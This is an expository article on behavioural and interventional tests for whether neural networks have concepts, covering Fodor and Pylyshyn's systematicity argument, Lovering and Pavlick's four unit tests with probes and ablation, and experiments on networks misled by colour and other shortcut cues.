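# Behavioural tests for whether neural networks represent concepts, independently of implementation

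## What would it mean for a network to have a concept, whatever it is built from?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to turn inputs, such as photographs, into outputs, such as the word "car". A concept is what a system must have to treat different things as being of one kind. A person with the concept "car" applies it to a taxi, a racing car and a rusting wreck, even though they don't look much alike. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s over whether networks can have concepts, and theories differ on what a concept consists of. More recently, researchers have turned parts of the question into tests that a network can pass or fail. These tests are behavioural in the broad sense that they concern what a network does, including after someone has altered its internal state, and do not depend on how it is built.

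The basic design of a network has stayed the same since the first ones, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, explain. Simple units pass numbers to one another along links, and every link has a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the link, adds up the products and applies a fixed function f to the sum:

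output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers and the w's are the weights. A common f leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit receives 3 and 1 over links with weights 2 and −4, the sum is 2 and the unit passes on 2. If the first weight is 1 instead, the sum is −1 and the unit passes on 0.

The units are arranged in layers. When the input is a photograph, the first layer receives numbers for the brightness and colour of each point and computes a new list of numbers from them. Each later layer computes another list from the previous layer's list. The last layer produces one number for each possible label, and the label with the highest number is the network's answer. The list of numbers that a layer computes from an input is the network's representation of that input at that layer. A learning algorithm sets the weights by comparing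 the network's answers with the right ones over many examples and adjusting the weights to reduce the errors.

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives the usual account of a network that learns to recognise animals. Early layers detect colours and textures, middle layers combine these into eyes, ears and fur, and the last layer combines those into cats, dogs and cows. Nobody labels the eyes and ears in the training pictures; the network learns to detect them because they help it recognise the animals. In one study that Räz reviews, researchers examined the inside of a network that had learned to recognise airfields and hangars, and concluded that it had also learned the concept "airplane". Räz cautions that "airplane" is the observer's word, and that the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars, which would fit the same regions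 of the same pictures.

The question gets harder when concepts combine. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) give the example of "car", which can combine with "grey" to form "grey car". The meaning of the whole follows predictably from the meanings of the parts. A concept without parts is atomic, one with parts is composite, and the parts are its constituents. (Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, call atomic concepts "primitive" and composite ones "complex".) A symbolic system combines discrete, reusable symbols according to rules, so its expression for "grey car" contains a symbol for "grey" that also appears in its expression for "grey cat". A network's representation of a grey car is a long list of numbers, no part of which is labelled "grey".

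### Three levels of description

One way to approach such a list is to ask what it does before asking what it looks like. The distinction comes from the neuroscientist David Marr (1982), who argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires descriptions at three levels, and explained them using a supermarket cash register.

A description at the first level, the computational level, covers what the device does and why. The cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are sorted into two piles and paid for separately. Buying an item and returning it should cost nothing overall. Together these conditions define addition, so they determine what the register has to compute without specifying how.

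The second level is the procedure and the form in which the machine represents its numbers. A cash register may use ordinary decimal digits, add from the right and carry when a column exceeds nine. The third level is the physical device. Wires and transistors can carry out that procedure, and so can a child with a pencil. Marr described the three levels as only loosely coupled, since each can be implemented in many ways at the next.

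A shopper could check all of those conditions at the till without opening the machine. Lovering and Pavlick similarly identify a symbolic concept by what a system does and why, regardless of whether the system stores lists of numbers or explicit symbols. But Marr placed the choice of representation at the second level, and two registers that always agree on the total may hold the prices in quite different forms. A description of only the final answers could therefore miss the parts that a symbolic theory requires. To address this, Lovering and Pavlick also ask how the system's behaviour changes when one concept is missing from a representation, a question that applies to systems made of any material.

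### The argument from systematicity

The best-known case against networks as models of the mind concerns whether their representations have parts. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two very simple machines that both infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The expression "A and B" literally contains the expression "A", and the rule works for any expressions in place of P and Q. The network has a node labelled "A and B" linked to a node labelled "A", and when the first becomes active, so does the second. The first node has no parts, although its label does, and changing the labels would not affect how the network runs.

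From there the argument goes in steps.

1. Thought is systematic: the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think certain others. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" and fails to understand "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from a phrase book could well know one sentence and not the other, but native speakers are never in that position.
2. Thought also seems to be productive. People can understand sentences they have never met, with no evident limit on how many, although their brains are finite.
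3. Symbolic systems explain both facts. If the two thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same parts, and the same rules put them together, then whoever can form one can form the other. A finite stock of parts and rules also yields endlessly many combinations.
4. The explanation works only if the parts keep their meaning from one combination to the next. Anything that is a brown cow is brown, and is a cow, because "brown" contributes the same thing in "brown cow" as it does alone. This is compositionality: the parts, and the way they combine, fix the meaning of the whole.
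5. Networks do not guarantee any of this. One can build a network with a node for "John loves the girl" and a node for "the girl loves John", but one can just as easily build a network with only the first.

Fodor and Pylyshyn relied mainly on systematicity. Productivity concerns what people could do with unlimited time and memory, and a defender of networks may reject that idealisation. It is much harder to deny that people who understand one of the John sentences understand the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn also anticipated the reply that one could choose to build only systematic networks. They answered that a theory of the mind has to name a mechanism that makes minds systematic, and that the only known mechanism was symbolic.

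Many people disagreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that researchers had already tried many times to give networks structured representations, so structure could not be what divided the two camps. Griffiths and colleagues sort the critics' replies into those arguing that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed and those arguing that people can be less systematic. For a long time, experiments gave the critics only limited support, because networks often failed to generalise systematically even after training on perfectly systematic data.

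Large language models weaken the old inference from systematic behaviour to symbols in the head, since they behave in much the same way without built-in symbols. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, an early model, produced had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Griffiths and colleagues find little in today's models of the patchy abilities that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn, though they do report gaps. A misspelling or a change of tone can still alter how a model responds to a dangerous request. These models do less to weaken the demand for a mechanism. They learned from human language, computer code and mathematics, which are all symbolic systems, and it remains unclear how systematic the same design would be without such training data.

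Fodor and Pylyshyn also conceded that a network "can perfectly well implement a Classical architecture at the cognitive level", using "Classical" to mean symbolic. The tests grew out of this concession. Their example was the VAX, a common computer of the time. Its circuits are a network of switching elements through which electrical activity spreads, yet the machine as a whole stores and manipulates symbols. A neural network might do the same, with lists of numbers in place of the circuits.

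They did not say how anyone would know that a given network had done so, as Lovering and Pavlick point out, but they did give part of an answer in their paper. A system that holds symbolic expressions does not count as symbolic in their sense unless its operation depends on the structure of those expressions. So finding something inside a network that looks like a symbol for "grey" would not be enough, because the symbol would also have to affect what the network does.

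### Fodor's five conditions

Anyone who goes looking for concepts in a network also needs to say what would count as one. Lovering and Pavlick started from Fodor's 1998 book *Concepts*, which lays down five conditions for any acceptable theory of them. Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review Essay*, give the list, which in plain words comes to this:

1. Concepts are particular things in the mind, and they act there as causes and effects. The thought of rain can make someone pick up an umbrella, even in a room without windows.
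2. Concepts are categories. Things in the world fall under them, so a person can apply a concept rightly or wrongly.
3. Concepts are compositional. They are constituents of thoughts and of one another, and the whole takes its content from them, as "grey car" does from "grey" and "car".
4. People learn quite a lot of their concepts.
5. Concepts are public. A child and a mechanic know very different amounts about cars, and both can have the concept "car".

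Lovering and Pavlick draw on these conditions for four unit tests, which are pass-or-fail checks on a system. They do not adopt the rest of Fodor's theory, which holds that having one concept never requires having any other and that most words have no definition. Lovering and Pavlick are willing to treat "ice" as a composite of "water" and "solid", the sort of definition Fodor distrusted.

There is no settled theory of what a concept is. In prototype theories, a concept is a bundle of typical features, which is why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. Fodor repeatedly objected that prototypes do not combine compositionally. In causal-model theories, a concept captures how a thing's features cause one another, as wings make flight possible. Lovering and Pavlick name Bayesian causal models, which express such relations as probabilities, as one alternative to Fodor's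 theory, and think the conditions they use would arguably carry over to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another view, which drops the first condition and treats concepts as abilities rather than things in the mind. Having the concept "cat" might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Räz adopts an undemanding version for networks that requires neither consciousness nor mental states. On this account, a network has some grasp of "cat" if its activity groups cats together and it represents some of what follows from being a cat, such as being an animal and usually having fur. A test of abilities suits this view better than Fodor's, which treats the ability as at most a sign of something inside.

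### Outputs, probes and interventions

The easiest evidence to gather comes from outputs. A researcher shows the network new pictures of grey cars, red cars and grey vans, and counts the correct labels. In the standard test for composite concepts, which Pavlick describes in the lecture slides *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks*, a network learns from blue squares and red circles and then has to name a blue circle. She says that passing is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the component concepts. A network may pass because its training data, which was too large to inspect fully, contained blue circles. A system that has the component concepts may fail because its perception is poor, or because red circles were so common in training that "red" was still the safer guess. It is disputed whether behaviour could ever be enough to decide whether a network has a concept.

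A probe tests the representation instead. It is a small classifier, often no more than a weighted sum with a cut-off. Once the network has finished learning, the researcher runs many pictures through it, records the numbers that one layer computes for each, and trains the probe to tell from those numbers alone whether the car was grey. If the probe then does well on new pictures, that layer carries information about greyness, or about something that went along with it. Räz's caution applies again here, because a set of examples only partly fixes which concept it stands for. If every grey car in the set stood on a wet road, the probe may have learned to detect wet roads. A probe's success also does not show that the network uses the information when it answers.

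To find that out, the researcher has to change the representation partway through the network, let the remaining layers compute from the altered numbers, and compare the new output with the old. One such intervention, removal, aims to delete a single concept. Once the researcher removes "grey", a network that relies on it should no longer be able to tell a grey car from a red one, but should still tell a car from a van. Another, a swap, replaces one value with another. If the researcher replaces "grey" with "red", perhaps taken from a second picture, the answer should change from "grey car" to "red car". Fodor and Pylyshyn described symbolic machines in a similar way, saying that a machine behaves quite differently if its symbols are changed. They had no such experiment for people, and inferred the parts of human thought from what people can say and understand. Griffiths and colleagues count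 causal interventions on representations among the tools that remain impractical to use on humans, whereas researchers can change any number in a network.

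## How can the required operations be specified without prescribing the internals?

Being able to change any number in a network is of little use until someone decides what should happen when the numbers change. Lovering and Pavlick decided this the way programmers do. Programmers often describe a piece of software by its interface, which specifies the operations it must offer and what each one takes in and returns, but not how the software does the work. They then write unit tests against that interface. A unit test for a sorting program might give it the numbers 3, 1 and 2 and check that it returns 1, 2 and 3. Every sorting method that works will pass, including one invented after the test was written.

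### The data types and functions

The specification describes a system that names the things it sees. It uses three types of data. X stands for things in the world, which in the experiments are pictures. Y stands for words. Z stands for internal states, meaning whatever the system computes between receiving the picture and naming it. The specification allows an internal state to be a list of numbers, as a representation in a network is, or a set of symbols, as it might be in a symbolic program.

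Six functions connect these types:

| Function | What it takes | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| `gt_label` | a thing | the correct word for it |
| `gt_describe` | the word for a composite concept | the set of its constituents |
| `encode` | a thing | an internal state |
| `predict` | an internal state | a word |
| `has_concept` | an internal state and a concept | true or false |
| `ablate` | an internal state and a concept | the internal state without that concept |

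The prefix "gt" stands for "ground truth", the answers that the testers treat as correct. The two functions with that prefix belong to the testers and serve as an answer key and a dictionary. For example, "dax" is an invented name for a picture of smooth-edged ovals arranged horizontally, so `gt_describe("dax")` returns "oval", "horizontal" and "smooth".

The other four functions belong to the system. It needs `encode` and `predict` for its ordinary job of naming pictures, but not `has_concept` or `ablate`. No network comes with those two, so researchers have to build and attach them, using a probe for `has_concept` and a removal method for `ablate`.

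Lovering and Pavlick use the letter Y for both words and concepts because they follow Fodor in treating a word's meaning and a concept as interchangeable. They acknowledge that people may have concepts they cannot put precisely into words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, allows that networks may also have concepts with no natural human description that still form a coherent, reusable unit inside the network. The specification offers no way to look for these, since a tester has to name a concept to test for it.

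### Four tests and where they come from

`is_grounded` requires that the system gives each picture its correct name:

`predict(encode(x)) == gt_label(x)`

This test merges two of Fodor's conditions, that concepts apply to things in the world and that different people can share them. If everyone who has the concept "dax" applies it to the same pictures, one set of correct labels covers both conditions. But Fodor's conditions concern the concept inside the system, while the formula concerns only the name the system outputs. A system could name every picture correctly even if its internal concepts had no tie to the pictures. Lovering and Pavlick rely on `is_causal` to rule this out. If the names are correct and depend on the internal concepts, then those concepts must be tied to the pictures.

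`is_token_of_type` requires that a single procedure can find each constituent in the internal state, whatever else is in the picture:

for every `c` in `gt_describe(gt_label(x))`: `has_concept(encode(x), c)` is true

The name comes from the philosophical distinction between types and tokens. If the word "rabbit" appears twice on a page, there are two tokens of one type. Lovering and Pavlick borrow an example from Fodor and Pylyshyn. From "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris", it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "rabbits" is the same concept both times, not merely a similar one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets a similar requirement when it defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different instances or contexts.

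Taken alone, the formula is easy to satisfy. A version of `has_concept` that always returned "true" would pass. The next test rules that out.

`is_modular` requires that removing one constituent leaves the others intact. If `z = ablate(encode(x), y)`, then:

`has_concept(z, y)` is false, and for every other `c` in `gt_describe(gt_label(x))`: `has_concept(z, c)` is true

Removing "John" from "John loves Mary" should leave "___ loves Mary", with a slot that another name could fill. If removing "John" also removed part of "loves", it would be hard to explain how people can put the same name into endlessly many sentences. Lovering and Pavlick split Fodor's condition that concepts are compositional into `is_token_of_type` and `is_modular`, and leave some aspects of it for later work.

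`is_causal` requires that the system uses the constituents when it chooses a name:

`predict(ablate(encode(x), c))` performs at chance if `c` is a constituent of `gt_label(x)`, and performs as `predict(encode(x))` does if it is not

This is Fodor's condition that concepts act as causes and effects. It is stricter than what machine-learning researchers usually mean by "representation". *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several disciplines use the term, describes a weak sense in which the activity of a network's middle layer represents the input even if nothing later depends on it. In the stronger senses, use is part of what makes something a representation. Success with `has_concept` shows only that the system represents the concept in the weak sense, whereas `is_causal` tests whether the system uses it.

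Lovering and Pavlick omitted Fodor's condition that people learn many of their concepts, because few people dispute that networks learn theirs. They only began to address his idea that someone can use a concept without seeing an instance of it, as when a person in a windowless room thinks of rain. In three of the four tests, the picture stays the same while the testers operate on the internal state, which partly separates the concept from what the system sees.

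### A symbolic system that passes

Lovering and Pavlick suggest picturing a symbolic system that would pass all four tests by construction. They draw theirs as a graph, in which nodes for the atomic concepts connect the features of a picture to a node for the composite concept. The graph for "dax" has a node for layout, a node for shape and a node for stroke, the quality of the edges. One can write its internal state as a record with three slots:

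(layout: horizontal, shape: oval, stroke: smooth)

`encode` fills the record's slots from the picture. `predict` looks the record up in a list of all the names and their definitions. If a slot is empty, it picks at random among the names that fit the other slots. `has_concept` checks whether a given symbol is in the record. `ablate` deletes that symbol, or does nothing if it isn't there.

- **`is_grounded`.** A picture of smooth ovals in a horizontal arrangement produces the record above, and the list gives "dax", which is correct. If the testers replace the ovals with rectangles and keep everything else the same, the shape slot changes to "rectangle" and the name changes to "blick", which is also correct.
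- **`is_token_of_type`.** The dictionary gives "oval", "horizontal" and "smooth" for "dax", and `has_concept` finds all three. "Slup" is a name for smooth ovals in a different layout. The symbol "oval" in its record is the same symbol, so the same check finds it there too.
- **`is_modular`.** Deleting "horizontal" leaves (layout: ___, shape: oval, stroke: smooth). `has_concept` no longer finds "horizontal" and still finds "oval" and "smooth".
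- **`is_causal`.** With the layout slot empty, three names fit the record equally well: "dax", "slup" and "surp", the name for smooth ovals in the remaining layout. The system answers "dax" a third of the time, which is chance. Deleting "rectangle" changes nothing, since the record doesn't contain it, and the answer is still "dax".

The last test, `is_causal`, is needed because a system can pass the other three without using the constituents it stores. Suppose `encode` also writes the finished name in a fourth slot of the record, and `predict` reads only that slot. The system still names every picture correctly, so showing it pictures can't distinguish it from the original. `has_concept` still finds the three constituents, and deleting "horizontal" still leaves "oval" and "smooth" intact. But the system fails `is_causal` because it still answers "dax" after the deletion, since `predict` never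 reads the layout slot.

A network has no labelled slots, but if it passed all four tests, Lovering and Pavlick would conclude that, for their purposes, it had implemented something functionally equivalent to the symbolic graph. They regard the tests as necessary but not sufficient for meeting Fodor's conditions.

### The pictures, the networks and the people

The experiments use pictures generated from eight atomic concepts: three layouts (horizontal, vertical and ring), three shapes (rectangle, oval and polygon) and two strokes (clean, also called smooth, and fuzzy). Each of the 18 combinations of layout, shape and stroke is a class with its own invented name. Each class has 1,000 training pictures, which vary in details such as the position and size of the shapes. Another version of the pictures adds colours that tend to go with particular classes.

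Generated pictures let the testers guarantee that a "dax" has the structure in the dictionary. Lovering and Pavlick defined it as made of "oval", "horizontal" and "smooth", whereas the structure of an everyday concept would be contentious. Keil and Wilson (2000) point out in *The Concept Concept*, their review of Fodor's book, that Fodor himself thought most concepts have no internal structure. Lovering and Pavlick describe their approach as giving Fodor the benefit of the doubt. They test whether networks fit key parts of his theory, not whether the theory is true of people.

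Five networks took the role of `encode`. Three had already learned from other pictures, and Lovering and Pavlick used them without further training:

- a residual network, a common design for image recognition, trained on the labelled photographs of the ImageNet collection;
- a residual network from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions;
- a vision transformer, also from CLIP, which has a different design.

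The remaining two were a residual network with random initial weights and a small four-layer convolutional network. Lovering and Pavlick trained both to distinguish the 18 classes, with no earlier training on images.

For `predict` and `has_concept`, they trained linear probes on the numbers that each network produced. Such a probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each layout ("horizontal", "vertical" and "ring") and chooses the layout with the highest sum. In this implementation, a network "has" the concept if a probe can learn to tell the layouts apart. For `ablate`, they used a method that deletes the information a linear probe relies on, and applied it to all three layouts at once. In most of the experiments, they treated each network as a single block and examined only its final representation.

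Lovering and Pavlick also required the probes to work on combinations missing from their training data. They call a group of classes that differ in only one respect a slice. "Dax", "slup" and "surp" form a slice for layout, since all three consist of smooth ovals. There are six such slices, one for each combination of shape and stroke. In the harder setting, they trained the layout probe on one slice, so every horizontal picture in its training data was a "dax", and then tested it on the 15 unseen classes. A probe that had learned to detect only horizontal ovals would fail on horizontal rectangles. In the easier setting, they trained it on all the slices but one, which left three unseen classes. The main results concern unseen classes, because performance on the seen ones was generally high.

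The formulas return true or false, but a trained probe is right some percentage of the time, so the testers counted anything above 75% as high accuracy. They call this threshold arbitrary. It is also more lenient for stroke than for layout or shape. Guessing gives 50% for stroke and 33% for the other two, so a stroke probe has to cover half the distance from guessing to perfect accuracy, while a layout or shape probe has to cover about five-eighths of it. For `is_causal`, they scored each answer twice. After they removed layout, the chosen name should match the true layout no more often than chance, but should still match the true shape and stroke.

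They also gave the naming task to 150 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants saw three examples of each class and then named new pictures. Across 1,500 answers, the majority choice matched the official label 63% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The mistakes followed a pattern; for instance, people routinely confused "gix" with "gip" because they found it hard to see whether an edge was clean or fuzzy.

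The networks could see these differences well, so `is_grounded` compares the networks with an idealised person who has perfect eyesight. Lovering and Pavlick defend this by separating concepts from perception, since someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept "cat". That defence is fair for people, but using an idealised person makes the test a weaker check on whether a concept is public than the formula suggests. The answer key comes from the program that drew the pictures, and real people disagreed with it more than a third of the time.

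### Neutral about the internals, but not blind to them

A specification can leave open how a system works and still require access to its internals. Of the four tests, only `is_grounded` relies on inputs and outputs alone, so testers could run it on a model they can reach only through a website. The other three require testers to read an internal state, and two of those also require them to alter it. The state can consist of either symbols or numbers.

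Engineers do write specifications that refer only to a network's inputs and outputs. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) test networks against rules of the form "if this is in the picture, then the network shall do that". One of their rules forbids a self-driving car's network to accelerate when another vehicle is within ten metres ahead in the same lane. They adapt an image generator to produce realistic road scenes that fit the condition, then check the network's output on them. The rule is deliberately looser than the Virginia traffic law it is based on, so that any breach of the rule is also a breach of the law. This kind of test can reveal that a car's network is unsafe, but it would not distinguish the "dax" system with three slots from the one with four.

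Tests that access a network's internals depend on tools the testers supply. Lovering and Pavlick say that their tests evaluate the whole system, including `has_concept` and `ablate`, so two systems with identical representations can get different results if one has a better method for removing concepts. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) present a specification language with the same dependence in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. It lets a developer require that whenever an image classifier outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" is more strongly present than "ears". To measure a concept's strength, they translate the classifier's representation into CLIP's and compare the result with captions that mention the concept. Whether a classifier meets a requirement therefore depends on how concepts are measured, and a different measure could reverse the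 result without any change to the classifier.

The choice of tool also needs limits, or the tests become too easy. Suppose the internal state is an exact copy of the picture, and `has_concept` is a complete image-recognition program. The program would find "oval" wherever there are ovals, but the tool would be doing all the recognition. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), which sets out criteria for a related question, requires that an intrinsically simple function, such as a linear one, connect the network's state to what it is supposed to represent. Lovering and Pavlick also use linear probes, though for the practical reason that their removal method deletes only linear information. Their written specification doesn't include this limit.

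Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement differently. They begin with a high-level model, H, that spells out which variables affect which. For "dax" this could be the symbolic graph. A low-level system, L, such as a network, implements H if changes to L have the effects that H predicts:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is a change to the network, and ω(i) is the matching change to the high-level model. "Run" computes all the values that result, and τ translates the network's values into those of the model. If someone sets the graph's layout node to "vertical", the graph outputs the name for smooth ovals in a vertical layout. The matching change in the network must produce the same name. This test is stricter than `is_causal`, which requires only that the system is reduced to guessing, but the tester has to commit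 to a full causal model of the steps in between. Which translations to allow also remains an open question, and Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules may lead people to find representations almost everywhere.

### What the specification gains and what it leaves out

The main advantage of this specification is that it applies one standard to any design. Researchers can put a transformer, a convolutional network and a symbolic program through the same four tests, and can replace a poor removal method with a better one without rewriting anything else. The argument between Fodor and his critics had lacked such a standard. In 2025, Griffiths and colleagues, including Pavlick, were still calling for a better theoretical understanding of when to conclude that one type of system implements another. The specification is one proposal for how to decide this. Because its tests are separate, a failure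 counts against a particular part of the theory, as when the four-slot system turns out to have constituents that do nothing.

The most obvious omission is order. "Oval and horizontal" is the same combination as "horizontal and oval", but a cat on a mat is not a mat on a cat, an example Pavlick herself uses in her slides. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, show why this matters for networks. Many networks seem to represent a set of features by adding up one list of numbers for each. If x is the list for "duck" and y is the list for "capybara", then x + y equals y + x, so a duck sitting on a capybara gets the same representation as a capybara sitting on a duck. One remedy is to transform each list according to its role before adding:

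r = Ax + By

A and B are fixed matrices, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another. A marks the animal on top and B marks the animal underneath, so swapping the animals now changes the result.

This remedy would complicate `is_token_of_type`. The duck on top would appear as Ax and the duck underneath as Bx, which may have almost nothing in common. A probe trained only on ducks on top could then miss the ducks underneath, and the network would fail the test even though it represented both scenes correctly. A specification that covered order would need a rule for whether a concept may have different representations in different roles.

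Many combinations are not simple conjunctions either. Keil and Wilson observe that a thing made only of plastic parts must be plastic, but a thing made only of small parts can be large. People also expect an arctic bicycle to have studded tyres, although studded tyres are not typical of bicycles or of the Arctic. Checking a list of constituents, as `gt_describe` requires, would not capture what these combinations mean.

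The specification also doesn't cover how a system should acquire its concepts. If a probe finds "horizontal" reliably after training on 15 classes but not after training on three, neither the formulas nor Fodor's conditions determine whether the network lacks a reusable concept or the probe needed more examples. Lovering and Pavlick suggest drawing further tests from theories of child development, which predict how and when people acquire particular concepts.

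### Judging symbols by behaviour alone

Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, took a very different route to a standard that prescribes no mechanism. They start from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a symbol means something only to someone, and only by agreement. Nothing in the cloth of a flag makes it stand for one country and not another. On this view, the thing to assess is how a system takes part in such agreements, and they list the traits to look for. Symbol users are:

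- receptive, in that they can pick up a new word from a definition or an example;
- constructive, in that they can coin a useful new term, as biologists did with "gene";
- embedded, in that they understand each symbol through its relations to the others;
- malleable, in that they can change a meaning on purpose, as mathematicians did when they extended "number" to the complex numbers;
- meaningful, in that they reason with what the symbols mean and can explain why a step is justified.

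The last item on their list is that symbol use is graded. A young child may be receptive but not yet constructive, and most adults never improve on a scientific concept. Santoro and colleagues therefore set no pass mark. They don't require perfect systematicity either, since adults score only 70–90% on some fairly simple tests of combining known parts in new ways. When they applied the criteria to the language models of 2021, they found that large models could conjugate an invented verb after reading its definition. The models also had some success at finding a concept that links theoretical physics, tennis rackets and sewing, such as strings. There was little evidence that models would coin a term or change a meaning to pursue a goal of their own.

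The two standards can give different results for the same system. The "dax" systems with three and four slots behave identically, so Santoro and colleagues' criteria would rate them equally, while `is_causal` distinguishes them. The three-slot system also passes every unit test but is a very poor user of symbols. It cannot learn a nineteenth name from a definition or propose that "dax" should mean something else.

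## Does the network apply the concept to the right things?

`is_grounded` is the easiest of the four tests to run because it needs only pictures and answers, but it is also easy to run badly. For example, if the ovals in the test pictures happen to be smaller than the rectangles, a network that relies on size will score as well as one that relies on shape. Lovering and Pavlick therefore used minimal pairs, which are pairs of pictures that differ in only one concept.

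### Pictures that differ in one respect

Their drawing program takes the atomic concepts and a set of background parameters, such as the positions and sizes of the shapes. They sampled 1,000 sets of background parameters and rendered each one in all 18 combinations of layout, shape and stroke, which gives 18,000 pictures. So each picture of smooth horizontal ovals has a counterpart with smooth horizontal rectangles of the same area and spacing. If a network labels the first "dax" and the second "blick", it must be responding to the shape, because nothing else has changed.

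On the default pictures, the models chose the right name about 98% of the time, which Lovering and Pavlick count as a pass. But those pictures had no feature that competed with the right ones, so Lovering and Pavlick added one to test how far the result would hold.

### When colour gives the answer away

In the colour version, each class had its own colour, say red for "dax". A training picture showed its class's colour with probability p, and otherwise one of the other 17 colours at random. Lovering and Pavlick used four values of p: 5.6% (one in 18, at which colour gave no information about the class), 90%, 99% and 100%. In the test pictures, colour was another background parameter, so all 18 pictures in a set had the same colour. A network that had learned only the colours would give all 18 the same name and get one right, or 5.6%.

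Every model did worse when colour correlated with class. When colour matched class in 99% of training pictures, the pretrained networks were still right about 75% of the time. At 100%, no training picture showed whether "dax" meant red things or smooth horizontal ovals, yet these networks still classified by form about half the time. The two networks trained from scratch did worse, which was one of the few clear differences between the two groups across the four tests.

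Lovering and Pavlick infer that training on labelled or captioned photographs had given the pretrained networks a bias towards shape over colour. But the comparison is not quite even, because the pretrained networks' weights were fixed and only the linear classifier on top could learn from the coloured pictures, while the other networks learned their whole representation from the task.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, work out why a common cue wins, in the simple case of a linear network. Suppose the training pictures fall into groups whose centres lie in perpendicular directions. After training, the weight w that the network gives to resemblance to one group's centre is, apart from its sign:

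w = πm / (s² + πm²)

Here π is the group's share of the training pictures, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and s² is the average spread of pictures around their centres. With m = 1 and s² = 0.1, a group with 95% of the pictures gets a weight of about 0.90, and a group with 5% gets about 0.33. With no spread, both would get 1. So the few pictures that contradict the shortcut affect the network, but less than the majority does whenever pictures within a group vary.

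The bias towards shape seems to come from the training material. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A residual network trained on ImageNet kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away texture, but only 28% after they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% under the same shuffling. Models trained on medical images relied more on colour. Burgert and colleagues also warn that a test which sets two cues against each other, as the colour experiment does, shows which cue a network follows when the two conflict. The network may still rely heavily on the other cue in ordinary pictures.

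### A symbolic system can make the same mistake

Lovering and Pavlick argue that calling a red "blick" a "dax" does not show that a network lacks the concept "dax". They point to naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier that represents its symbols explicitly. It treats each feature as separate evidence and multiplies the odds.

Suppose such a model sees smooth horizontal rectangles in red. The correct name is "blick", which differs from "dax" only in shape. The picture is a little unclear, so the shape favours "blick" by 20 to 1. Both classes are equally common. In training with p at 99%, red appeared in 99% of "dax" pictures and in 1/17 of 1% of "blick" pictures, so the colour favours "dax" by

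0.99 ÷ (0.01 / 17) = 1,683 to 1

Multiplying the two gives 1,683 ÷ 20, or about 84 to 1 for "dax". The model answers "dax", and given its training it is right to. The same calculation for the other values of p gives:

| How often a class has its colour | Colour evidence for "dax" | Combined odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | 1 to 1 | 20 to 1 for "blick" | "blick" |
| 90% | 153 to 1 | about 8 to 1 for "dax" | "dax" |
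| 99% | 1,683 to 1 | about 84 to 1 for "dax" | "dax" |
| 100% | unlimited | certainty for "dax" | "dax" |

A clearer picture could reverse the two middle rows. In the last row, evidence from shape can't help unless the model assigns some probability to things it has never seen.

The model had the symbol "rectangle" when it made its mistake. A network that had never represented the shape could give the same wrong answer, and `is_grounded` would score the two alike. Fodor's conditions do not distinguish these cases either, since they specify little about how a learner should treat misleading examples. Lovering and Pavlick call for finer criteria to distinguish systems that have grounded symbols but faulty learning from systems that lack grounded symbols.

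### Misleading cues in larger models

Much larger models make the same kind of error on photographs. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 misleading cues from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene that leads a model to answer "rainy". They generated pictures with and without each cue, and kept only cues that lowered at least one of three models' accuracy by 30 points or more. OpenAI's o3 answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 50% of questions about generated pictures containing the cue, on which guessing would score 41%. Selecting cues this way makes such scores lower than they would be on a random sample. The models date from early 2025 or before.

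The more telling result is that further training on some of the cues raised one model's accuracy on cues it was not trained on from about 35% to 78%. This is easier to explain if the model could already detect the relevant features but weighted them badly, as the naive Bayes model does. The training also lowered the model's overall performance by 14%.

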